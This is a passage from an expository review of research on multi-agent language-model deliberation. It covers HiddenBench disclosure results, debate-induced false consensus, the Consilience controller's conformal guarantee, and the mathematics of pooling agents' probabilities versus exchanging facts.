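Batra and colleagues also ran the most direct recent test of the critics' claim. They held debates among three copies of the same model (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B) on questions about knowledge, values and safety. In the control condition, called reflection, each agent reconsidered its own answer for the same number of rounds without seeing the others' answers. This separates the effect of discussion from that of extra thinking. The table covers three rounds of debate on questions with a known answer, excluding those with numerical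 answers or unreadable responses.

| Measure | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority accuracy after debate, compared with the initial vote | +1.2 points | +0.5 points (could be chance) | +1.2 points |
| Questions on which all three agents gave the same wrong answer, compared with reflection | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |

Debate made the majority's answer slightly more likely to be right, but it also made the groups unanimously wrong more often. When the agents began with a two-to-one split and ended in agreement, they settled on the initial majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. A user who took unanimity as a sign of reliability would be misled more often after a debate.

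Batra and colleagues examined longer debates, of twelve rounds, on questions where the agents had initially disagreed. The effective number of independent voters among the three agents was 1.02 to 1.07 after debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after reflection. By the formula above, those figures correspond to correlations of at least 0.9 after debate and less than 0.4 after reflection.

A low effective number after debate does not by itself show that debate failed, because three agents that pooled all their evidence perfectly would always agree and have an effective number of one. Debate helps only if the shared answer is better than the answers it replaced, and here it was better by about one percentage point at most.

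Earlier studies point to the same kind of failure but give less evidence of its size. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) examined 100 failed debates by hand and attributed 65% of them to agents reinforcing one another's wrong assumptions. Because the sample included only failures, it doesn't show how often debate causes them. *Judging with Many Minds* (2025) found that when models debated how to grade other models' work, their biases grew in the first round and showed little sign of shrinking later. Batra and colleagues tested models with roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters, and nobody appears to have published a comparable test on the leading models of late 2026.

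### When all the evidence misleads

Discussion can also make a group more confident in a wrong answer even if its members reason correctly. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's model with σ = 2, suppose that +1 is correct but each of five members holds a different source worth −1. Each member alone would be about 62% sure of the wrong option. If they share everything, the total is −5, and each becomes about 92% sure of that option.

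A silent vote would also be unanimous and wrong, but the members would be less certain. Discussion cannot correct the error because all the members lack the same information. They would need a new source, such as a search, measurement or calculation.

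## Whether models disclose the evidence that only they hold

Dietrich and Spiekermann's case for deliberation depends on members sharing evidence that others lack. Most of the experiments in the last two sections couldn't test whether models do this, because every agent saw the whole question. HiddenBench can, because a group can reliably solve its tasks only if the agents share their private facts during the discussion.

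### Building the 65 tasks

Li and colleagues wrote three of the tasks themselves, including the evacuation task, and adapted five from experiments on people. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, wrote the other 57. They instructed it to give each task at least three options, one private fact per agent, and shared facts that point to a wrong option. An agent with the shared facts and any single private fact should still prefer that wrong option. Removing any one private fact from the full set should leave the right answer uncertain.

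GPT-4.1 produced 200 candidate tasks. Li and colleagues ran each one ten times with dispersed evidence and ten times with the full profile, using GPT-4.1 agents that did not talk to one another. Only 57 candidates met the accuracy limits given in the first section. Meeting these limits shows that one agent's facts are too few and that all the facts together are enough, but not that every private fact is necessary. A group may therefore solve some tasks after sharing only part of its evidence.

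An agent is scored as correct if its final vote matches the answer supplied with the task, regardless of its reasoning. For the 57 generated tasks, GPT-4.1 proposed that answer and usually reached it again when it had all the facts. A model that reasons differently could lose points for a defensible choice, but it would lose them with the full profile too, so the gap between the two conditions is more informative than either score alone.

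Before the discussion, each agent receives its facts in one shuffled list, with no sign of which facts are private.

### How the groups scored

Li and colleagues first gave GPT-4.1 agents the same three handwritten tasks as the people in the first section.

| Condition | GPT-4.1 agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersed evidence, before discussion | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| Dispersed evidence, after discussion | 23.3% | 38.5% |
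| Full profile, before discussion | 73.3% | 60.4% |

GPT-4.1 solved the tasks better than people did when given all the facts, but it was worse at pooling them. Discussion closed 31% of GPT-4.1's gap to its performance with the full profile, compared with just over half for people.

The main test covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, with ten runs of every task. On average, 30.1% of agents were right after discussing dispersed evidence, compared with 80.7% of single agents that had all the evidence. Gemini-2.5-Pro did best, rising from 21.7% before discussion to 67.1% after it, but it reached 98.1% with all the evidence. GPT-5-Nano did not improve with discussion. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning finished 75 percentage points below its score with all the evidence, and the GPT-5 models did not do much better in groups than the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. A model's accuracy with all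 the evidence was therefore a poor predictor of how well several copies of it would pool that evidence.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, but some newer ones have the same problem. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, report results for two 2026 models from DeepSeek's V4 series. When the agents simply took turns to speak, groups running V4-Flash decided correctly on 38.4% of HiddenBench tasks and groups running V4-Pro on 43.1%. With all the evidence provided at the start and no discussion, the figures were 90.7% and 95.4%. The leading closed models of late 2026 appear to have no published HiddenBench results.

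### Why private facts do not come out

Li and colleagues varied the discussion in several ways to find the cause. The table shows GPT-4.1's results on the three handwritten tasks.

| Change to the discussion | Agents correct afterwards |
|---|---|
| None (15 rounds) | 23.3% |
| 5 rounds | 10.8% |
| 20 rounds | 13.3% |
| Agents told to be very cooperative | 24.2% |
| Agents told to think step by step | 22.2% |
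| Agents told that their information differs | 36.7% |
| Agents told to share all their information | 46.7% |
| One agent in four told to dissent | 49.2% |

With only three tasks, small differences mean little. The drop between 15 and 20 rounds could be due to chance, since the margins of error overlap. But longer discussions and a more cooperative tone did not bring GPT-4.1 close to the 73.3% it achieved with the full profile.

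Telling the agents that their information differed helped more, which suggests that they left out facts partly because they didn't know the others lacked them. HiddenBench is harder in this respect than many real applications, where a developer knows which documents each agent has read and can tell the agents. Even an explicit instruction to share everything closed less than half of the remaining gap. HiddenBench's limit of one or two sentences per message may have contributed, because an agent can't fit eight facts into two sentences, though it has fifteen rounds in which to mention them all.

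Appointing one dissenter among four agents raised GPT-5-mini from 0% to 27.8% but lowered Gemini-2.5-Flash from 88.9% to 30.6%. Li and colleagues suggest that imposed opposition can disrupt a group that already shares its facts well.

Larger groups usually gained less from discussion. GPT-4.1's score rose from 16.7% to 51.4% in groups of three, from 7.2% to 32.1% in groups of four, and from 1.7% to 2.3% in groups of seven. Li and colleagues conclude that adding agents makes the failure worse, but each group size had its own tasks, with only five each for groups of five, six and seven. Groups of six also scored higher than groups of five (28.3% compared with 18.0%).

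Larger groups also have more to disclose. *Proxifield* (2026), which uses the same tasks to compare ways for agents to communicate, explains that HiddenBench gives each agent one private fact, so the number of private facts determines the number of agents. If each private fact has an 80% chance of coming up, independently of the others, a group of three brings up all its private facts 51% of the time, and a group of seven 21% of the time. Accuracy could therefore fall as groups grow even if agents in larger groups were just as willing to share.

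The most informative test distinguished failing to share facts from failing to use them. On 18 tasks, Li and colleagues attached each agent's complete list of facts to its first message. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. In another condition, an extra agent summarised in every round what the others had disclosed, but it couldn't add facts that no agent had mentioned. Accuracy then rose only to 24.1% for GPT-4.1 and 71.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash.

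Li and colleagues conclude that agents can use private facts once someone states them, but fail to consider what others might know but haven't said. In a summary for the ICML conference, they add that agents kept repeating the facts they all had and rarely asked for anything else. In the better discussions, agents running Gemini-2.5-Pro remarked that a point was new to them and asked for missing facts. Agents in the worse discussions agreed on East Town before disclosing the private facts. Bauer and Haret's theory likewise predicts that agents won't disclose private facts once their group agrees.

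The agents were forced to disclose every fact before anyone had argued for an answer, so the result doesn't show that they would give proper weight to a fact that surfaced after the group had settled on an answer.

### Exchanging facts before deciding

If agents can use the facts but don't volunteer them, a better procedure might be enough to get them to share. Li and colleagues tested a short procedure. In each of two rounds, every agent shares one or two facts relevant to the decision and gives one reason the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and votes. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

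| Model | Ordinary discussion, all 65 tasks | Ordinary discussion, 18 tasks | New procedure, same 18 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | about 34% | 3.7% | 80.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 55.0% | 17.3% | 72.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 39.4% | 4.3% | 74.3% |

All three models scored at least 30 points lower on the 18 tasks in the middle column than on the whole benchmark, even though 15 of those tasks were a random sample and the other three were the handwritten ones. Li and colleagues don't explain the difference. The benefit may therefore be smaller than the gap between the last two columns, but 80% would still be a large improvement on 34%. (The 34% is GPT-4.1's average for groups of three and four, weighted by the number of tasks.)

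Extra computation is unlikely to explain the improvement, because two rounds and a vote are much shorter than the fifteen-round discussions in which GPT-4.1 had done best. However, Li and colleagues do not report how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) the models used.

The procedure closely follows Dietrich and Spiekermann's advice to be participatory, because every agent has to contribute facts in every round. It is less clear that it follows their advice to be neutral, because agents choose which facts bear on the decision. In the evacuation task, an agent that knows nothing about the dam might not think a high river is worth mentioning.

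Asking for a reason against the leading option also favours one side. On HiddenBench this is harmless, because the leading option is almost always wrong at the start. On ordinary questions the leading option is often right, and the same request could cause the kind of one-sided disclosure that overturns a correct majority in Bauer and Haret's example. Li and colleagues did not test the procedure on questions where the first vote would have been right, so its effect on a normal mix of questions is unknown.

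### Consilience: choosing what to ask and whom

Consilience, the framework Babu and colleagues propose, has a *controller* that decides after each message what the group needs next, whereas in a fixed procedure every agent gets the same request. The controller doesn't answer the question or supply any facts. Each turn has five steps.

1. **Measure the discussion.** Every agent reports how probable it considers each option. The framework combines these reports with an analysis of the transcript to measure uncertainty, disagreement, repetition, new evidence, length and premature agreement. A weighted sum of the six measures gives a score, and lower scores are better.
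2. **Propose a request.** The controller picks one of four: challenge the leading option, explain a disagreement, supply a new fact, or hear from an agent that has said little. Some versions can also call a vote.
3. **Try out the alternatives.** The framework generates the message that each possible request would produce and calculates the score that would follow. The *regret* of the proposed request is the difference between its score and the best score available. If the regret exceeds a set threshold, the framework substitutes the best request.
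4. **Choose a speaker.** Challenges and explanations go to the agent whose beliefs differ most from the group's. Requests for facts go to the agent that has spoken least.
5. **Update or stop.** The chosen message joins the transcript, and the cycle repeats until a vote.

Babu and colleagues tested four controllers, including a set of fixed rules, a small trained network and a language model. The fixed rules did best. Averaged over twelve models, groups using them solved 83% of HiddenBench tasks, compared with 26% for groups whose agents took turns. They also beat the full profile with eleven of the twelve models, by an average of 13 points. With the small Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy was 9.2% when agents took turns, 26.7% with the full profile and 64.4% with the fixed rules. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the fixed rules reached 100%.

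Groups that discuss can score higher than agents given the full profile, so the full profile is a useful benchmark but not an upper limit. Agents with the full profile voted without discussion, and a model that sees every fact at once can still overlook one or fail to combine two. Discussing the facts one at a time, with comments on which options they rule out, may help a weak model reason.

Results on a second test set, generated by a language model, support the same conclusion. Travellers with private preferences chose among four holiday plans. The right plan had the highest total score, counting +2 for each satisfied "must", +1 for each satisfied "prefer", −1 for each matched "avoid" and −2 for each matched "reject". Here the values are added, as in Dietrich and Spiekermann's simulations, and a program checks the totals. Twelve models averaged 37% accuracy when shown every preference,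 50% after taking turns to speak, and 67% with the best controller.

### What the statistical guarantee covers

Babu and colleagues call the controller's actions certified. The certificate comes from *conformal prediction*, a method for setting a threshold that new cases will rarely exceed. They run *n* discussions in advance and record the regret of the controller's proposal at a given round. For a permitted failure rate α, the threshold is the *k*-th smallest regret, where

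*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number

With 19 earlier discussions and α = 0.1, *k* is 18. If a new discussion is statistically interchangeable with the earlier ones, its regret is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks. The new regret is therefore no larger than the 18th smallest earlier regret at least 90% of the time.

This guarantee covers only the proposal's regret on the framework's own score, which rewards confidence, agreement and new evidence. A group can have all three and still be wrong, and Babu and colleagues state that the guarantee doesn't cover the correctness of the answer. It also applies to one round at a time, not to the whole discussion. Later rounds need an extra assumption, because replacing a proposal changes the discussion that follows.

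A poor controller can also meet the guarantee. If its proposals were usually poor, the earlier regrets would be large and the threshold would be high, so the regret from a new proposal would still fall below it 90% of the time. At a 10% failure rate, the threshold is infinite when there are fewer than nine earlier discussions, so every request passes.

The threshold adds little in practice either. To calculate the regret, the framework has to try every request first, so it already knows which one scores best. On the twelve models, the fixed rules averaged 83.0% with the threshold and 82.4% without it, and the other three controllers also changed by little more than a point at most. (The comparison isn't exact. The accuracies with the threshold are all multiples of 1/45, which suggests that they cover 45 tasks instead of 65.)

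### Where the gain comes from

The large improvement over taking turns must therefore have another source, and adaptive control is only one possibility. In Consilience, each agent sees its private facts under a heading that marks them as visible only to that agent, and is given a rule to share evidence that helps the group. HiddenBench's ordinary instructions include neither the heading nor the rule. Li and colleagues had already found that telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information differed, or telling them to share everything, raised accuracy considerably.

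Several of Babu and colleagues' own tests suggest that the exact choice of request matters less:

- Removing any one type of request lowered average accuracy by at most 4.6 points, from 88.1% to 83.5%. Asking quiet agents to speak mattered most, followed by asking for new facts.
- Choosing the speaker by Consilience's method was hardly better than going around the group in order. It improved the framework's score slightly more, but had slightly higher regret.
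- With Qwen3-8B, random choices among the requests that passed the threshold gave 82.75% accuracy with two of the controllers, whose discussions averaged nearly ten rounds. The two controllers that stopped after about three and five rounds scored 64.5% and 63.0%.

The last result suggests that continuing to ask matters more than finding the ideal question. The experiments did not include a simple turn-taking discussion with the same labels and the same request for facts, so it is unclear how much of the 57-point gain requires a controller.

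Babu and colleagues didn't match computation between the methods either. With four agents and four possible requests, every turn requires four trial messages and sixteen new belief reports, compared with one message when agents take turns. Leaving out the threshold would avoid most of these trials with almost no loss of accuracy.

Consilience fits the advice to share widely, because it directs requests for facts to the agents that have spoken least. It also discourages repetition, which limits the advantage of facts that everyone holds. But it rates a message as new evidence by whether the message supports or eliminates an option, so it could still favour facts that do this alone over facts that matter only in combination. Like Li and colleagues' procedure, it has been tested only on problems where private evidence changes the answer.

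### Roles, labelled moves and a minority report

Prakash (2026), in *From Debate to Deliberation*, tested a more elaborate design on a wider range of problems. In Deliberative Collective Intelligence (DCI), one copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash defines the problem, a second suggests possibilities, a third looks for weaknesses and a fourth combines the results. Each proposes a solution before seeing the others'. The group then examines up to five options, labelling each contribution as one of 14 types, such as a proposal, a challenge or a revision of the speaker's own view. The agents score the finalists, and a fallback rule picks a winner if they haven't converged after two rounds. The output also includes unresolved objections, a minority report and conditions for reopening the decision.

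The 45 tasks covered software design, policy, risk, disagreements, late evidence, hidden profiles and routine decisions. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, graded the outputs from 1 to 10 for qualities such as completeness and reasoning, without being told which system had produced them. The scores therefore reflect a model's judgement of each answer, whereas HiddenBench compares each answer with a fixed one. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 graded 20 of the outputs and also put DCI above free debate.

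| System | All 45 tasks | 40 non-routine tasks | 5 hidden-profile tasks | 5 routine tasks | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCI | 8.24 | 8.60 | 9.56 | 5.39 | 237,565 |
| Free debate | 7.75 | 7.65 | 9.03 | 8.58 | 9,458 |
| One agent | 8.84 | 8.96 | 9.25 | 7.88 | 3,809 |
| Four answers, best one chosen by a model | 8.78 | 8.77 | 9.30 | 8.86 | 31,987 |

DCI's advantage over free debate on all 45 tasks was 0.49 points (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 1.12), so it could be due to chance. On the non-routine tasks the advantage was 0.95 points (0.41 to 1.54). More than half of that came from ten software-design tasks on which free debate did unusually badly. On the other 30 non-routine tasks, the average advantage was about half a point. The non-routine averages follow from Prakash's scores for each type of task.

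Simple voting, Prakash's term for choosing the best of four independent answers, beat DCI overall and on the non-routine tasks. It also scored higher for depth of reasoning and for how easily someone could act on the answer, but lower for identifying risks. A single agent did better still, using about 1/62 as many tokens as DCI. DCI's failure on routine tasks is a warning for structured discussion in general, because its agents raised artificial disagreements about problems that had clear answers.

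DCI scored highest on the hidden-profile tasks, but this is weak evidence about disclosure. There were only five such tasks, and the published pseudocode gives every agent the same problem. The single agent also received the full problem and scored 9.25. "Hidden profile" here seems to mean a problem that requires several perspectives, rather than one in which each agent lacks some of the facts. The result may show that DCI helps agents combine considerations, but it can't show whether they disclose private facts if they all have the same facts.

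In other respects DCI follows the advice on deliberation. Every agent contributes before hearing the others, and the group collects evidence for and against each option, not just the leading one. But the individual parts have not been shown to help. Removing the roles, the labels or the convergence procedure left average scores the same or slightly higher, with differences small enough to be due to chance.

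### Comparisons at equal cost

None of these three designs was compared with independent agents that wrote the same amount of text. He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, make that comparison. They work out how many independent agents a discussion's tokens would pay for, then compare the group with one such agent, with a majority vote among all of them, and with *pass@n*, the probability that at least one of the *n* agents is right. If an agent is right about a given task with probability *p*, then for that task

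pass@n = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

No method that picks one of the independent answers can beat pass@n, even with a perfect judge. This makes pass@n a demanding standard even on a hidden profile, where a vote usually fails. If *p* is 8% on every task, at least one of twelve agents is right 63% of the time. A group that beats pass@n must have solved some tasks that none of the independent agents solved.

He and colleagues tested four ways of organising a group on HiddenBench with Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model. Two beat pass@n, with 88% accuracy against 69% and 96% against 65%. The other two scored 37% and 69%, against 70% for pass@n. Across three model sizes, groups beat pass@n when agents forwarded their private facts. When all agents had the same information, existing discussion methods did not beat a vote using equal compute, consistent with Choi and colleagues' results.

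This is the best evidence that disclosure, rather than extra computation, helps groups with dispersed evidence. Mansuri and colleagues point out that asking one agent repeatedly can't assemble clues that other agents hold. Computation isn't perfectly matched, because He and colleagues count only the tokens that agents write, and agents in a discussion also have to read one another's messages.

They also trained models to disclose private facts, using only those of the model's own opening messages that covered the agent's private facts, and no information about the right answers. After two rounds of this training on a related benchmark, groups also did better on HiddenBench. To select messages this way, the developer must know which facts are private, and a developer who knows that can have a program forward them instead, as in He and colleagues' more successful groups.

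### When agents cannot share everything

When each agent has a large collection of documents, forwarding every fact becomes impractical, and agents have to ask for what they need. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026), one agent knew an error code and another had a repair manual with 16 or 64 entries. Messages were limited to 64 tokens. When a fixed rule sent as much of the manual as would fit, groups running Qwen3.5-9B or Qwen3.5-27B answered 74 of 100 questions correctly. When the first agent could send the error code before the other replied, they answered all 100 correctly. This advantage disappeared when a compact encoding made the whole manual fit in one message.

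Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model, left the code out of its request in 32 of 50 cases, and asking first gave it no advantage. Even the successful agents had an easier task than those in HiddenBench, because they knew exactly what they were missing. An agent that has never heard of the dam can't ask about it by name and can only ask broad questions, such as whether anyone knows something new about the river.

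Telling agents to share everything would solve most HiddenBench tasks, but it would be wrong for an agent that holds a patient's records or a client's secrets. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026) tests whether agents give the right information to the right recipient, ask for what they lack and avoid serious privacy breaches. The best model scored 0.62 out of 1.

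## Whether exchanging conclusions can replace exchanging evidence

An agent that is not allowed to share a patient's records can still report how likely it considers a diagnosis. In many debates among language models, the agents likewise exchange answers or confidence levels but not the underlying facts, even when nothing is secret. In Choi and colleagues' martingale model, they exchange only answers. Sharing only conclusions sometimes loses no information, but at other times it loses everything that matters, even if every agent is honest and reasons perfectly.

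### Combining probabilities without double counting

Suppose three agents are judging whether a machine is faulty. All three have read an inspection report that puts the odds of a fault at 1 to 4, a 20% probability. Each also has a private sensor that is right 70% of the time, and all three sensors signal a fault. A fault signal is 7/3 times as likely from a faulty machine as from a sound one, so each agent's odds become 1/4 × 7/3 = 7/12, or about 37%. Every agent votes "no fault", and the average of their probabilities is also 37%.

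The combined evidence supports the opposite conclusion. Each of the three signals multiplies the inspection's odds by 7/3, so together they give odds of about 3.2, or a probability of 76%. No average of the three reports can reach that figure, because all three are 37%.

Multiplying the agents' odds doesn't work either. The result is (7/12)³, or about 0.2, which is a probability of 17%. Each agent's odds already include the inspection, so the product counts it three times. Dividing by the inspection's odds twice removes the two extra copies:

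(7/12)³ / (1/4)² ≈ 3.2

For *n* agents with odds O₁ to Oₙ, and odds C based on their common evidence alone, the rule is

group odds = (O₁ × O₂ × … × Oₙ) / Cⁿ⁻¹

*A Multiplicative Formula for Aggregating Probability Assessments* (Bordley, 1982) derives a multiplicative rule of this kind from axioms, and *Bayesian Group Belief* (Dietrich, 2010) derives it from Bayes' theorem. In terms of odds, each agent's private evidence multiplies the common odds C by some factor L, so the agent's odds are C × L. The odds given all the evidence are C multiplied by every agent's L. Replacing each L with that agent's odds divided by C gives the rule.

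The formula no longer contains the private evidence, so nobody needs to describe it. In one of Dietrich's examples, a juror notices a suspicious smile that the other jurors have no concept of. The juror can still contribute this observation by reporting a probability.

The rule requires the agents' private evidence to be *conditionally independent*, meaning that once we know whether the machine is faulty, one sensor's reading gives no further information about another's.

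When this holds, the rule can solve a hidden profile. In the earlier example, three jurors all know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows one exonerating fact that the others don't. Suppose the odds of guilt start out even, each incriminating fact doubles them and each exonerating fact halves them. The common evidence gives odds of 4 to 1, and each juror reports 2 to 1. The rule gives odds of 2³/4² = 1/2, or a 33% probability of guilt. Combining the jurors' odds with the common-evidence odds can therefore produce an acquittal without anyone mentioning an exonerating fact, which a vote could not do because all three jurors would vote guilty.

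The weight given to agents' agreement should therefore depend on their initial beliefs. The table shows Dietrich's figures for two agents who both report 75%.

| Probability from the common evidence | Correct probability for the group |
|---|---|
| 10% | 98.8% |
| 25% | 96.4% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 50% |

If the common evidence already supported 90%, both agents have found evidence against the hypothesis, and together they should be less confident than either is alone. An agent that sees only the other's 75% can't tell this case from the others. Giving more weight to better-informed agents would not help, because every weighted average of 75% and 75% is 75%.

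A developer can estimate the common-evidence odds by asking another copy of the model that sees only the common evidence. But models from different developers may interpret that evidence differently. In Dietrich's more general rule, each agent reports its probabilities before and after considering its private evidence. The group multiplies the changes together and applies the result to a compromise starting point, such as the average of the agents' initial probabilities. Averaging is less of a problem here because those initial probabilities all rest on the same evidence.

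### Evidence that only some agents share

The correction removes only the evidence that every agent has. Suppose the common evidence gives even odds, agents 1 and 2 have both read a document that triples the odds, and agent 3 has read a different document that divides them by four. Counting each document once gives odds of 3/4, a probability of 43%. The rule gives 3 × 3 × 1/4 = 9/4, a probability of 69%, because it counts the first document twice, even though no agent has repeated anything. Dietrich proves that evidence held by some agents but not all makes their private evidence correlated, even when the separate items are independent of one another.

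One solution is for agents 1 and 2 to tell agent 3 what their document contains, which makes it common evidence, so the original rule works. The other is for agents 1 and 2 to report an additional probability based only on the evidence they share. Dividing by those odds, 3 to 1, gives the correct 3/4. In the worst case, every possible subgroup shares something that nobody else has, and a group of n agents needs 2ⁿ − 1 separate probabilities, or 31 for five agents and 1,023 for ten. Agents that each search a large collection of documents could easily end up with such overlaps.

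In *Multi-agent decision making*, Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) multiplied models' probabilities without correcting for overlap. They treated what each model had learned in training as its private evidence and assumed that the options started out equally likely. Five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different family, answered six sets of multiple-choice questions. Multiplying their probabilities gave an average accuracy of 76.3%, compared with 74.0% for a vote over the same number of sampled answers and 74.2% for the best debate arrangement.

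Part of this advantage came from a small network trained to correct the models' probabilities, and multiplying uncorrected probabilities helped only marginally. The models' training data also overlap, which makes the combined probability too extreme. If five agents each report 60% for the same reason, multiplying their odds gives 88%. The preferred answer stays the same, so accuracy can remain high even when the stated confidence is badly wrong. Every agent saw the whole question, so the test did not measure how well multiplying probabilities works when agents hold facts that the others lack.

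The same work includes a theoretical limit, based on a 1953 theorem by David Blackwell. For an ideal reasoner, the result of any vote or debate is never more useful than all the agents' private information put together. Exchanging conclusions can at best equal a complete exchange of evidence. (Groups using Consilience could beat the full profile because language models aren't ideal reasoners.)

### Two agents who both report 50%

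Chu and Shen give an example in which exchanging conclusions does not help. One agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type the customer received. The two types are equally likely in each case, and the order has no influence on the delivery. Each agent therefore correctly reports a 50% chance that the types match. They would report 50% whichever type they had seen, so no formula can extract any information from their reports. If they instead share which type they saw, they can tell with certainty whether the types match.

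This is the purest form of neglected complementarity, and the evacuation task is a less extreme case. The facts about the river and the dam matter little separately, so agents that exchanged only probabilities would report roughly what the common evidence supports. The pooling rule would then return roughly that view, which is wrong. The rule can solve the jurors' hidden profile, though, because each exonerating fact is some evidence of innocence on its own.

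More rounds don't help with the connectors. A line of theory that began with Robert Aumann in 1976 concerns ideal reasoners who take turns stating their estimates and updating on what they hear. Two such reasoners will soon nearly agree, no matter how much each of them knows. But they may agree on a poor estimate, as Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021) point out in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*. With the connectors, both reasoners start at 50%, so neither ever has a reason to change its estimate.

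Frongillo and colleagues prove that near-agreement does imply accuracy if the agents' evidence consists of *substitutes*, meaning that one agent's evidence is worth less to someone who already has the other's. They measure worth by how much the evidence reduces the expected squared error of an estimate, and the condition must still hold as the conversation narrows down what each agent might know. An estimate of 50% for a yes-or-no question has a squared error of 0.25. Learning only which connector was ordered leaves the error at 0.25 and so is worth nothing, but for someone who already knows which connector arrived, it reduces the error to zero and is worth the full 0.25. The connectors are the opposite of substitutes because knowing one makes learning the other worth more.

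Kong and Schoenebeck (2022) reach a similar conclusion in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* for conditionally independent evidence, the case the pooling rule covers. When agents with such evidence hold similar beliefs, they have pooled their information.

Language models are not ideal reasoners, and Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, replace the assumption of ideal reasoning with learning from experience. Two parties predict the outcomes of many cases, exchanging only their predictions for several rounds on each case before learning the true outcome. Their final predictions can match the best model, from a chosen class, that uses both parties' data. This guarantee requires that whenever such a model beats a constant guess, a model using only one party's data does too, even if only slightly. A single connector never beats a constant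 guess, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Agents debating a single question also lack the long record of outcomes that the method requires.

The connector example depends on the two types being equally likely. If 60% of orders and 60% of deliveries were type A, an agent that saw type A would report a 60% chance of a match, and an agent that saw type B would report 40%. Anyone who knew these rates could work out both connectors from the two reports. Two reports of 40% would mean that both connectors were type B and certain to match, whereas the pooling rule would give about 29%.

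### Probabilities compared with facts

Chu and Shen tested these limits on language models, using artificial tasks for which they could calculate the exact probability an ideal reasoner would give. They distinguish three requirements for useful communication. *Sufficiency* means the type of message can carry what the decision needs, *selection* means agents send the relevant facts, and *utilization* means the recipient uses them correctly. They mainly tested Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, and used Gemma-4-E4B as a check on a different model family. When agents sent facts, they chose which ones and a program copied the values, so the agents could not misquote their evidence.

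The first task resembles the faulty machine. Three agents had sensors that were right 70% of the time, and all three saw an inspection that was either 75% reliable or uninformative. Chu and Shen scored the predictions by *log loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happens. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives a log loss of 0.69.

| Method | Both Qwen models | Gemma |
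|---|---|---|
| Average of the probabilities | 0.514 | 0.534 |
| Multiplied odds without the correction | 0.560 | 0.546 |
| Multiplied odds with the correction | 0.440 | 0.483 |

For the Qwen models, 0.440 is the best possible score, and they also reached it when they received the sensor readings themselves. The correction mattered only when the inspection was informative, reducing the loss in those cases from 0.638 to 0.398. Gemma's loss was higher because it misjudged 8 of its 96 private probabilities.

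In the second task, one agent knew a customer's requirements for connector type, capacity and temperature, and the other knew the product's specifications. The pooling rule was right in 44 of 60 cases with each of the three models. When a program forwarded the facts to a model instead, each model was right in all 60. Both Qwen models had reported exactly the right probabilities, so the errors came from exchanging probabilities instead of facts.

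Even 44 out of 60 is less impressive than it looks. Only 18 of the 64 possible combinations of order and product are compatible, so an agent that always answered "no" would be right 46 times. The pooling rule is also right 46 times when applied to all 64, and no other way of combining the two exact probabilities can do better. Neither agent's probability depends on which connector it sees, so a matching pair produces the same two reports as a mismatched pair.

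Most real evidence probably lies between these two tasks. To test such a case, Chu and Shen gave two agents each a sensor reading and one digit of a two-digit code. Neither digit alone was informative, but whether the two matched was a further clue about the answer. They calculated how much higher log loss would be if the agents reported exact probabilities instead of exchanging the facts, and then measured the difference. The table shows the five settings with 70% reliable sensors.

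| Reliability of the clue from both digits | Predicted extra loss | Measured extra loss, Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 70% | 0.060 | 0.057 |
| 90% | 0.275 | 0.290 |
| 98% | 0.457 | 0.457 |
| 100% | 0.541 | 0.541 |

Across all nine settings, the prediction was off by at most 0.020. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B followed the theory less closely. When it received all the facts, 19 of its 288 predictions were invalid, mostly because its answer contradicted the probability it gave. With the heavy penalty for invalid answers, pooling probabilities beat exchanging facts in six of the nine settings, but among valid answers, exchanging facts was better in all nine. A program that applies a formula to incomplete information can therefore be safer than an unreliable model with complete information.

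### Sending the right facts

The third task is the error-code lookup from the previous section, where asking first raised the Qwen models' score from 74 to 100 out of 100. Exchanging probabilities doesn't help here, because half the entries in each manual call for service, so both agents start at 50%. The pooling rule was right in 52 of 100 cases.

Asking first had no advantage when both agents knew the code from the start, because the agent with the manual could send the right entry immediately. The advantage also disappeared when the message limit rose from 64 to 1,024 tokens, because the whole manual fit within the limit. Asking first therefore helps only when the agent holding the evidence doesn't know which part is relevant and messages are too short to include all of it.

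Models that didn't know the code chose entries less well than the fixed rule, which filled the available space. The rule sent seven entries, while Qwen3.5-9B sent 2.8 on average and Qwen3.5-27B sent 4.9. The needed entry reached the final reader in 29 cases out of 100 with the rule, 10 with the 9B model and 19 with the 27B model. The models' overall scores were 66 and 69, respectively, and came mostly from guesses.

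Asking first also fails when the agent doesn't send the code. Qwen3.5-9B sometimes sent an empty message instead, which accounted for all 18 of its errors in the exchanges where agents took turns. In 17 of those errors, the final reader was completely certain of its wrong answer. Gemma omitted the code much more often, but it was right in all 16 cases where both the code and the needed entry arrived.

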